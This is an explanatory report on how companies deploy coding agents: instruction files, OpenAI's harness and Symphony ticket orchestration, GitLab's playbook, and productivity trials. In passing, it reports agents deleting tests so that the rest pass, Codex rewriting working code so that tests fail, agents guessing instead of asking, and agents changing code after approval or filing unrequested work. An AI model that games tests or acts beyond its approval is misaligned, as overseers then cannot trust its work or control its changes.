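Instructions go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates the file. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files still listed version 18 for 13 days, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026).

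Many companies seem to neglect these files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8 per cent of AI configuration files in private repositories from 27 companies never changed after their first commit. In popular public projects, Zarzycki found that 81.8 per cent of instruction sets had changed at least once. The two studies count different things, but the contrast suggests that findings about maintenance in public projects may not hold inside firms.

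Xu and Wu tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another, for example printing messages instead of logging them. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. All 80 runs passed their tests, so the tests did not detect that the new code broke the project's convention. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

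Xu and Wu attribute this to how models receive the two sources. The instruction file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models are trained to give less weight. This training helps protect them against prompt injection, but it also makes them favour an outdated instruction file over current code.

A stale file can be worse than none. Mohammadi and colleagues scored agents' choices, such as whether to calculate money in whole cents or in decimals that a computer can only approximate. Agents made the better choice every time when given a correct written standard, 33 per cent of the time when given only good code as a guide, and never when given a standard that demanded the worse practice.

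As a remedy, Xu and Wu tested one sentence in the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent, and every run passed its tests. But in all 40 projects the documentation was outdated. In the invoice ticket the documentation is right and the code is wrong, so the same sentence could lead an agent to preserve the bug.

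It is less clear that too much context makes agents less accurate. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had tested the common advice to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, a fact worked as well 128,000 characters away from the edit as next to it. The material around the fact may matter more, but there were too few runs to be sure. Agents succeeded in 5 of 6 runs when irrelevant text was in separate documents, and in 3 of 12 when irrelevant code was inside the files they had to edit.

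### Harness engineering at OpenAI

An agent's harness consists of the tools, documents, tests and automatic rules around the model that guide and check its work. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product in which agents wrote all the code. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

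Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had it add the missing tool, document or check to the repository. Like Han, they found that knowledge had to be in the repository, and they moved more and more of it there from chat threads and online documents.

They first tried one large AGENTS.md, but it crowded out the task, made every rule look equally important, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. The plans include a log of progress and decisions, so a later agent can find out why an earlier one made a choice. This arrangement depends on agents following the pointers, and the 12 openings in 347 runs suggest they may not do so without prompting.

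The team also turned many of its preferences into automatic checks. Each business area has fixed layers, and a linter rejects code that depends on a layer it should not use. The error message includes instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them when it needs them. Agents can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs to confirm that a bug is gone.

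Agents tended to copy patterns already in the code, including bad ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and set up recurring agents to find violations and propose repairs. Another agent looks for outdated documents. Agents do most of the review, and human review of pull requests is optional. Engineers still start ordinary tasks with a prompt, so the account is mostly about delegated agents, with some scheduled maintenance.

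The result is hard to generalise because OpenAI sells the agent it used, had no comparison team, and began without old code or rules. Lopopolo warns that the agents' ability to complete whole features depends on this repository's structure, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over years. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, says a harness can make developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far" and should direct human input to where it matters most.

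### GitLab's playbook

GitLab, which makes a platform for hosting and testing code, sets out a process for existing repositories. The agent fetches a ticket, works out a plan with a person and writes a technical specification. It then writes the code, runs the automatic checks and revises the code if any fail. A separate review looks for flaws before anyone opens a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. Regular maintenance follows, such as looking for documents that no longer match the code.

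GitLab's playbook tells teams to start every feature with a failing test, which defines when the agent has finished. If an agent produces bad code, the team should add a test, a linter rule or a document instead of rewording the prompt, because these additions remain in place for later sessions. The playbook divides instructions into three layers: about 20 lines of personal preferences, a project file with commands and conventions, and occasional files for particular modules.

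Before a team moves beyond autocomplete, GitLab wants the repository to reach level 2 of 3 in four areas: automatic checks, documentation, testing and review. Level 2 in documentation requires both an AGENTS.md file and a description of the architecture. The levels give a team concrete targets, but GitLab presents no data showing that repositories at level 2 get better results.

Two of GitLab's safeguards show how context can preserve a mistake. Before an agent reorganises old code, GitLab recommends writing tests that record what the code does now. In the billing system, such a test would record 220 as the expected total unless a reviewer recognised the error. GitLab also suggests a check that fails if the number of tests falls, because agents sometimes delete tests to make the rest pass. That check would not detect an agent that kept the test but changed its expected total from 216 to 220.

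The playbook's main success story is a project with 135,000 lines of code, 95 per cent of them AI-generated. Four engineers completed 259 merge requests in two weeks. GitLab attributes this to the checks and documents that the project had from its first day but, as with OpenAI's product, there was no comparison with a project that lacked them.

### Do instruction files improve results?

Controlled tests are less encouraging than these company accounts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. A task counted as solved if the final code passed all the task's tests.

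| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model | Less-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | Less-known projects | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones. The agents did respond to the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they also ran more tests and read more code. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend omitting generated files for now and writing down only what an agent cannot learn from the repository, but GitLab suggests generating a first draft.

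Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 per cent of attempts without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8 per cent without one and 56.9 per cent with one. Khatri traced the near-misses he examined to errors in design or execution and found no missing fact that the file could have supplied. With only 17 tasks, though, the experiment had just a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

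One file did change how an agent worked. After reading its warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks, but the suite's running time is the kind of local fact that an agent would otherwise discover slowly.

These experiments are a weak test of whether giving an agent business rules helps. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each ticket into a precise task with its own specification, which removed much of the ambiguity that domain context would resolve. Both experiments also judged success by tests, so a file that prevented an untested mistake would not have improved the results. The experiments show that a typical instruction file adds little when the task is already clear. Mohammadi and colleagues show that an agent cannot do without a fact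 it needs and cannot get elsewhere.

AI configuration files may benefit code quality in real projects. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied public repositories that adopted agents as their first AI tool. A measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53 per cent in repositories without these files and 27 per cent in those with them. The repositories with files were also more popular and active, so better engineering habits could explain the gap. The gap could also easily be chance, because the two estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors if they are independent.

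Atlassian claims a much larger gain. It reports that, in an internal benchmark, agents given the context it supplies produced 44 per cent more accurate results with 48 per cent fewer tokens. The vendor has not published the benchmark, so outsiders cannot check the tasks, the comparison or the scoring. The result may also concern a different kind of context from the files in the controlled tests, and it does not directly contradict those tests.

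### When writing it down pays

Writing context down takes time now and saves time only when later tasks use it. Suppose it takes two hours to agree on the tax rule with accounts, put it in a file and add a test. If this saves ten minutes on each invoice ticket, the team recovers the two hours after 12 tickets. For a single ticket, putting the rule in the request would be quicker.

If someone also spends 30 minutes a month keeping the billing instructions correct, two invoice tickets a month save only 20 minutes, so the initial two hours are never recovered. Six tickets a month save an hour, which leaves 30 minutes after upkeep and recovers the two hours in four months. At 15 tickets a month, it takes one month.

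The extra computing cost is small by comparison. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, developer-written files raised the average cost of a task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.15 to $1.30. At $60 an hour, the extra 15 cents would pay for nine seconds of a developer's time. Errors can matter far more. A rule that prevents one batch of wrong invoices may be worth keeping even if agents rarely need it. An outdated rule can cause the same error in every task that uses it.

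A firm that delegates many similar tasks to agents therefore has more reason to write its rules down than one that uses agents occasionally. The initial work is probably greater in an old codebase, where more rules are unwritten and the people who made them may have left. This could contribute to the weaker gains some firms see in old codebases.

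## How a ticket starts an agent and becomes a pull request

Once a company has written down its rules, an agent can work on a ticket without a developer working alongside it. Something still has to start the run, give the agent the right ticket and code, and stop it if the work is no longer wanted. Vendors describe how they have built these steps in their specifications and product documents. These documents are good evidence of how a system is meant to behave, but they do not show whether it produces good code.

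### Three triggers

The simplest way to start an agent is to assign it a ticket. With GitHub's Copilot agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, a developer opens an issue, selects Copilot from the list of assignees and can add instructions. According to GitHub, this always creates a pull request, and Copilot requests the developer's review when it finishes. According to GitHub's documentation from June 2025, only people with write access to the repository could start the agent, and GitHub hid other people's comments from it. A support worker without that access could report the wrong invoice total, but a developer would have to assign the ticket to Copilot.

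A run can also start when a ticket changes, usually when its status does. Atlassian says agents in Jira can pick up work automatically when it "moves into a certain status". If a team creates a "Ready for agent" status for this, moving a ticket there is much the same decision as assigning it to an agent. But if the team attaches the trigger to its existing "To do" status, a manager tidying the backlog could start a dozen runs without meaning to.

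The third kind of trigger is a program that scans the backlog, the list of work that nobody has started. Atlassian's agent loops continuously search for well-defined, unassigned tickets and pass them to Jira Coding Agent, which writes and tests the code and opens a pull request. Nobody chooses the ticket or changes its status, so the program has to determine whether the ticket is clear enough. Atlassian's announcement gives no criteria for "well-defined". The invoice ticket describes the problem and when it happens, so a program with no information about the missing tax rule could easily classify the ticket as complete.

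One product can offer several triggers. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* documents two commands that let an automated workflow assign Copilot to an existing issue or create a new session for it. Knowing that a company uses Copilot's agent is therefore not enough to tell whether it delegates single tickets by hand or runs agents from rules.

### Why OpenAI built Symphony

OpenAI has published a detailed design for starting agents from tickets. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe how their team, which had stopped writing code by hand, came to build Symphony. Each engineer opened several sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave each one a task, read the output and corrected the agent. Most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and lost time on tasks that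 had stalled halfway.

The engineer who built Symphony similarly writes in *Building Symphony* that even the smartest engineers lost track after several hours on half a dozen parallel tasks. Both accounts come from the same company and neither includes measurements, so the figure of three to five is an informed impression, not an established human limit. It also applies to separate conversations rather than agents, since Pack at Salesforce ran up to twenty agents from a single session.

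Keeping track of several sessions takes effort that the chaining model in the economics section left out, and this gives firms a further reason to use automatic triggers. To avoid that effort, a team at OpenAI stopped supervising sessions and let agents take work from Linear, its issue tracker. The first version was a Codex session that checked Linear and started other agents, but it was unreliable. The team eventually wrote the design as a specification and had Codex build a working version from it.

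### From an open ticket to a running agent

Symphony polls the tracker, meaning it fetches the current list of tickets at regular intervals. The loop below is simplified from the *Symphony Service Specification*, with the default settings filled in.

```
every 30 seconds:
    for each ticket with a running agent:
        if the agent has been silent for 5 minutes:
            stop it and schedule a retry
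        if the ticket is done or cancelled:
            stop the agent and delete its workspace
        else if the ticket has left the active states:
            stop the agent but keep its workspace

    for each ticket in an active state, most urgent first:
        if 10 agents are already running: leave the loop
        if the ticket already has a run or a retry: skip it
        if it is in "Todo" and a blocker is unfinished: skip it
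        open the ticket's workspace, or create one
        build the prompt from WORKFLOW.md and the ticket
        start an agent

when a run ends:
    if it failed: wait 10 s, 20 s, 40 s ... up to 5 minutes
    if it ended normally: wait 1 second
    start another run if the ticket is still active
```

The active states are "Todo" and "In Progress" unless the team chooses others. Symphony scans the tracker and uses each ticket's status to determine whether it qualifies, so in practice a person or an agent triggers the work by putting a ticket into an active state. Polling also means that a restart loses little. Symphony keeps no database of its own, and after restarting it reads the tracker again to find the tickets that still need an agent.

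A ticket must have a title, a state and two identifiers, but its description can be empty. The selection rules don't check whether the request makes sense. Symphony would accept the invoice ticket without the tax rule, or even a ticket that contained only the words "fix invoices".

Symphony takes tickets in order of priority, oldest first when priorities are equal. It claims each ticket before starting an agent so that a second agent doesn't start the same work. By default, up to ten agents can run at once, and a team can set lower limits for particular ticket states.

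These limits cover running agents but not pull requests waiting for a person. The reviewer in the earlier example can read 12 pull requests a day. If each agent finishes one every two hours, the team could run only three agents during working hours, or one around the clock, without exceeding that number.

Each ticket has its own workspace, a directory named after the ticket's identifier. The agent must start there, and later runs for the same ticket reuse the directory. The team supplies short scripts, called hooks, that run when Symphony creates a workspace or before each run. Hooks can, for example, copy the repository, which Symphony doesn't fetch itself, and install the software it needs. Separate directories stop two agents from overwriting each other's files, but if both change the same function, the conflict appears when someone tries to merge the second change.

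Symphony then builds the prompt from `WORKFLOW.md`, a file in the repository. The file contains settings, such as the polling interval and the number of agents, and a template for the instructions, with gaps for the ticket's title, description, labels and other fields. OpenAI's team used this file to record steps that people had followed but never written down: mark the ticket as in progress, attach the pull request, move the ticket to review and add a video. Symphony applies changes in the file to every later run without a restart.

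Symphony does not include comments in the ticket fields it passes to the template. If someone in accounts commented on the invoice ticket that tax applies after the discount, the agent's first prompt would not include that comment. For the agent to see it, the template would need an instruction to fetch comments from the tracker.

### Running, retrying and stopping

The agent works in turns, and a turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and gives an answer. If the ticket is still active, Symphony then tells the agent to continue in the same session, up to a default limit of 20 turns. At the limit, Symphony closes the session and, a second later, starts a new one if the ticket is still active. *Building Symphony* explains that the limit is meant to help when the text already in a session keeps the model repeating itself without making progress.

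Symphony treats work as finished when the ticket's state changes. An agent that corrects the invoice total but leaves the ticket "In Progress" will receive instructions to continue working.

A run fails if, for example, the agent's program crashes or a turn lasts more than an hour. Symphony waits 10 seconds before the first retry, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and five minutes before each later retry. The growing delay helps with temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, but not persistent ones. The settings include no maximum number of attempts, so a run that always fails would keep restarting until someone moved the ticket.

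A person also stops an agent by moving its ticket. If the ticket goes to "Done" or "Cancelled", Symphony stops the agent at the next poll and deletes the workspace, so a mistaken click can destroy any work the agent has not saved elsewhere. Moving the ticket to a state that is neither active nor finished, such as one for paused work, stops the agent but keeps the files.

The same rule can stop an agent that changes the ticket's state itself. For example, an agent might move the invoice ticket to "Human Review" and then start uploading the video. If the next poll comes before the upload finishes, Symphony stops the agent. A team should therefore make the state change the last step in `WORKFLOW.md`.

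### Handing the work to a person

Symphony reads the tracker, but the agent normally updates it by posting comments, linking the pull request and moving the ticket. A successful run can end with the ticket in a state such as "Human Review" instead of "Done". At OpenAI, a product manager or designer can file a feature request and get back a packet that includes a video of the feature working in the product, without opening the code.

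If the result is wrong, the reviewer has to send the ticket back. When a run goes badly wrong, Symphony's builder rewrites the ticket's description and moves the ticket to a state called "Rework". In his `WORKFLOW.md`, he instructs the agent to start these tickets from scratch and avoid the earlier approach. This works only if the team has added "Rework" to the active states. Some teams at OpenAI have as many as 12 states, which cover much more of the process than writing code.

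If the reviewer accepts the change, an agent can also merge it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe agents that watch the automated tests, rerun unreliable ones, update the branch and resolve conflicts with other people's changes. This is useful in a large repository, where the main branch may change several times while a pull request waits. However, an agent may then edit the code after a person has approved it. If another developer has changed the billing function in the meantime, customers could get a different version from the one the reviewer read, unless the team requires a second review after a conflict.

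### A React upgrade that waits for Vite

Some tickets have to wait for others. In OpenAI's example, the team wanted to upgrade React, a library for building user interfaces, but first needed to move the application to Vite, a tool that turns a web application's source files into a form that browsers can load. The team therefore marked the React ticket as blocked by the Vite ticket.

Suppose both tickets are in "Todo". At the first poll, Symphony starts an agent on the Vite ticket and skips the React ticket because its blocker is unfinished. The Vite agent opens a pull request and moves its ticket to "Human Review". The React ticket still waits, because a ticket under review doesn't count as finished. Once a person has accepted the migration and the Vite ticket has moved to "Done", Symphony starts an agent on the React ticket at the next poll. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that the agents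 did wait for the migration to finish.

The rule has two gaps. Symphony treats a cancelled ticket as finished, so if the team cancelled the move to Vite, an agent would start the React ticket even though the application was not ready for it. Symphony also checks blockers only for tickets in "Todo", so an agent would start at once if someone moved the React ticket straight to "In Progress". A team that relies on blockers needs to check the dependent tickets whenever it cancels a ticket or moves one by hand.

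### Plans, follow-up tickets and work nobody requested

Agents can create these dependencies too. An engineer files a ticket asking for a plan, and an agent writes one after studying the code and the team's documents. When the engineer is satisfied, the agent divides the plan into tickets and records which ones depend on others. Symphony's builder used this method to move a codebase from an in-house framework to tRPC, a library that connects the parts of a web application. The agent produced more than 20 tickets in phases, and each phase's tickets became available when the work they depended on was finished.

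How much time this saves depends on how quickly developers review the work. Suppose 20 tickets take an hour each and fall into three phases of 6, 10 and 4. A single agent would need 20 hours, while ten agents could do each phase in an hour and finish in three. But if each phase has to wait for a developer to review the one before, and she reviews only at the end of the day, the migration takes three days however many agents are available.

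Agents at OpenAI also file tickets on their own. If an agent finds slow code or a better way to organise a module while working on a task, it files a new ticket to keep the current change small. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that people evaluate and schedule these tickets later, and that agents pick up many of them.

The specification does not require that evaluation. If an agent files the new ticket in a state that Symphony ignores, the ticket waits for a person. If it files the ticket in "Todo", another agent starts within about 30 seconds, and the team gets a pull request that no person requested. The second agent may file tickets too.

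Extra work depends on how many new tickets each finished ticket produces. If the average is r, and r is less than 1, each requested ticket leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) tickets, including itself. At 0.5, ten requests become 20 tickets, and at 0.9 they become 100. At 1 or above, the expected number of tickets has no limit. If a person approves only one follow-up ticket in five, an r of 0.9 falls to 0.18, and ten requests become about 12 tickets.

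To test Symphony under load, its builder made a simple to-do application with none of the usual preparation for agents. He then filed a ticket called "Manage This Project", which told an agent to keep checking the board and filing feature requests in an endless loop. Other agents picked up the requests. They constantly broke each other's work, got stuck on conflicts and struggled to set up a working copy of the application, though Symphony itself ran without trouble. Nothing in Symphony stopped the loop, but the ticket had asked for it, so the test does not show that agents would fall into one unprompted.

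OpenAI sees the ease of opening tickets mostly as an advantage. Engineers can ask what would happen if they rewrote the back end in another language, and discard the answer if they don't like it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say a wrong answer costs the team "near zero", but that leaves out computing costs and the time someone spends reading the result. They also report 500 per cent more merged pull requests on some teams, a figure that would include any work people would not have requested before.

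### What a team gives up

When OpenAI's engineers moved from sessions to tickets, they could no longer correct an agent while it worked, and some results were not at all what they wanted. As in its earlier harness work, the team responded by adding tests, tools and documentation to the repository, which takes longer than correcting an agent in a session.

Symphony's builder argues that steering individual sessions is like micromanagement and does not scale. That seems right for recurring faults but less convincing for a single unusual ticket, where one sentence from a developer halfway through might have saved the run.

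A ticket-triggered agent also has nobody to ask. In the version of the specification that OpenAI published in April 2026, a run fails immediately if the agent requests input from a user, and Symphony then schedules a retry. An agent that asked about the tax rule would fail, start again and probably ask the same question. The fuller *Symphony Service Specification* lets each team decide how to handle such requests, as long as the run does not wait indefinitely. A team could have the agent post its question on the ticket and move the ticket to a "Needs information" state, which would stop the run until someone replied. But the agent would have to recognise that something is missing, and the agents that Mohammadi and colleagues tested often guessed instead.

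OpenAI's engineers use Symphony for most routine implementation, but they still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems and on work that needs strong judgement or expertise. It is hard to tell in advance which tickets are routine, because seeing the ambiguity in a ticket can require knowing the business well. The invoice ticket, for example, looks like a simple bug to anyone who doesn't know about the tax rule.

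The team also found that it had defined the agents' role too narrowly. In early versions, it only asked Codex to implement a task. In later versions, it gave Codex an objective and the tools to read test logs, respond to review comments and open several pull requests for one ticket. This makes the agents more useful, but a broad objective makes it harder to predict from a ticket what an agent will change.

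### Who can start a run, and who has to approve it

Symphony's specification requires each team to choose and document its own controls for approvals and sandboxing (limiting which files and network services a program can reach). In the specification's example for a trusted setting, the system approves every command and file change automatically. Starting an agent in a separate workspace does not by itself limit what its commands can reach.

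The specification advises teams not to trust text just because it came from their own tracker, since an outsider may have written it. It suggests limiting Symphony to certain projects or labels, and restricting the tool that agents use to read and change Linear. OpenAI's implementation keeps the Linear token away from the agents and passes their requests on for them. An agent therefore can't leak the token, but it can still change any ticket the token gives access to unless the team restricts the tool.

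GitHub's agent has more of its limits built in. In the June 2025 documentation, Copilot could push code only to branches whose names began with "copilot/", and GitHub's automated workflows, which include a project's usual tests, did not run on its code until a person with write access approved them. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* still tells users to click "Approve and run workflows" if nothing is happening. This lets a person check the agent's code before the workflows run it, but every pull request has to wait for that approval. Microsoft also says that sessions time out after an hour and advises users to retry by removing Copilot from the issue and assigning it again, whereas Symphony would retry by itself.

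The table compares these systems with GitLab's playbook, in which a person takes part from the planning stage.

| System | What starts a run? | Who can start one? | Where does a person have to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symphony | A poll finds a ticket in an active state | Anyone, including an agent, who can put a ticket into that state | Nowhere by default; the team can add a state such as "Human Review" |
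| Jira, status rule | A ticket moves to a chosen status | Anyone who can move the ticket there | Depends on the workflow that the team sets up |
| Jira, agent loops | A scan finds a well-defined ticket with no assignee | The program, within limits set by the team that runs Jira | Before merging |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A person assigns an issue, or an automated workflow does | A person with write access, or a workflow with a suitable access token | Before GitHub's automated workflows run on the code |
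| GitLab's playbook | A person begins work with an agent, which fetches the ticket | A developer on the project | At the plan, before coding |

These products are at different stages of release. GitHub says Copilot cloud agent is available on all paid Copilot plans, but an administrator must enable it for business customers. In July 2026, Atlassian added automation rules and a template for assigning agents as work moves through Jira, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian evolves Jira into an orchestration hub for developers and AI agents* (2026). ChannelLife lists Jira Coding Agent and the agent automations among the features that paid Jira Cloud customers get at no extra cost. The loops that scan the backlog were still in private early access in September 2026, so few companies can have used them for long.

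OpenAI calls Symphony a "low-key engineering preview for testing in trusted environments" and does not plan to maintain it as a product. A company that adopts the design must build or adapt its own version and is responsible for the controls that the specification leaves open.

With Symphony or a Jira status rule, anyone who can move a ticket can start an agent. Many companies gave support staff, contractors or customers permission to move tickets when doing so only rearranged a list. They should check who has that permission before they switch on the first rule.

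## Controlled experiments with human developers

Randomised trials test whether AI saves developers time by randomly choosing which developers get the tool or which tasks allow it. A difference too large to be luck is then probably due to the tool. Simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is a poor test, because keen users may already have been faster or may have picked easier work. The 95 per cent intervals below give the range of effects that fit each trial's data reasonably well.

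### Copilot in 2022 and 2023

The often-quoted figure that Copilot makes developers 55.8 per cent faster comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use Copilot, which was then only an autocomplete tool. All the programmers could see the 12 tests that the server had to pass, and they were paid more for finishing faster.

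Developers who finished the task took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8 per cent with a confidence interval from 21 to 89 per cent. These averages leave out those who didn't finish, so the groups being compared are no longer determined by chance alone. The researchers did not examine code quality. The task, a small new program that came with its own tests, was also much easier to specify than a change to an old billing system with unwritten rules.

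The effect was smaller in ordinary work at companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, run between September 2022 and December 2023. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot weeks or months before the others. Developers who used it completed about 26 per cent more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

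Access was assigned at random, but developers still chose whether to use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, so the researchers estimated the gain for developers who used the tool because they were offered it. In a simplified case, if 40 per cent of a group adopt a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10 per cent, the gain per user is 25 per cent. A manager who only offers the tool should expect the smaller, group-wide gain at first.

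The estimates for the three companies were 27, 18 and 54 per cent, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42 per cent of the participants. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21 per cent. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests more often after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of successful builds (attempts to turn source code into a working program) fell by about 17 per cent.

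### When experienced developers were slower

Both Copilot results come from prompted assistance with tools that are now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested newer tools in a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large public projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

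Each developer listed real issues from their own project, with a limit of two hours for each, and forecast how long every issue would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then allowed or banned AI for that issue. The developers recorded their screens, submitted their pull requests for the project's usual review and reported their total time, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The researchers calculated the effect as:

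effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

The result was +0.19, so a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The interval for the increase is 2 to 39 per cent.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 38 to 39 per cent. Peng and colleagues' freelancers instead underestimated Copilot's benefit, putting it at 35 per cent when the measured figure was 56. Developers can therefore overestimate or underestimate the gain.

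The trial tested the effect of allowing developers to use AI, and they could choose not to use it. When they did, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The slowdown therefore reflects a mix of prompted help and supervised agents, and doesn't show what happens when a developer hands over a ticket and works on something else.

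Becker and colleagues considered 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, although the researchers trained them in it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict review standards. The researchers say the result does not show that AI is unhelpful in other settings or that later tools would not help in this one.

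### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

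By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, so the trial lacked the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided issues that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two. The true overall saving is 22 per cent. If she withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures only 5 per cent. Randomising the remaining eight cannot correct this, because the other two never enter the trial.

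The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder too. Developers who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy struggled to say how long a task had taken them. One participant did not complete any of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates understate the gain. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large the increase was.

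An outside reanalysis supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers did submit those tasks, so the gain on the tasks they withheld could be even larger.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. Assigning people would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the rule on AI use, but even more of them might refuse to join. Microsoft's Copilot trial had a similar problem and ended early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI tools and wanted access.

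### Copilot against a more autonomous agent

A trial that compares two AI tools doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an agent that plans its own steps, edits files and runs code. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on similar tasks: analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project or fixing a bug. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had not solved alone.

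With Copilot, 25 per cent of solutions were correct (about 5 out of 20), compared with 60 per cent with OpenHands (about 12 out of 20). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), as chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2 per cent of the time. For correct solutions, participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. The OpenHands figure rises to 27.9 minutes when the agent's working time is included.

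The agent therefore halved the user's effort but did not deliver the work sooner. A developer benefits from that only if she can do something else while the agent works, as the developer who delegates the invoice ticket does. Participants in the trial had nothing else to do, and one described just sitting there. The time comparison is also based on only about five correct Copilot solutions.

This trial is the most direct evidence here on moving from prompted assistance to a delegated agent, but it was small and its participants were new to agents. Three of its four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. More than half of the participants said they understood Copilot's output better, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Participants also tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

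### Understanding the code afterwards

A developer who understands less of the code may be less able to review it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

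The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. For example, they had to recognise which functions it contained or predict what would happen if a certain line changed. Nobody had told them there would be a test. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features to the game with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but scored worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, nearly 80 per cent of chatbot users would have beaten the average agent user. The agent group did only slightly better at adding features, even though it started from better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better at adding features. This comparison is less reliable because the tool affected how good the first version was.

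How students reviewed the agent's edits may also matter. They accepted everything with one click about half the time, and went through the files one by one only 14 per cent of the time. Those who sometimes checked file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions, still below the chatbot users' average, while those who sometimes let edits through by typing the next request averaged 62 per cent. But these groups had only seven and six people, and the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand.

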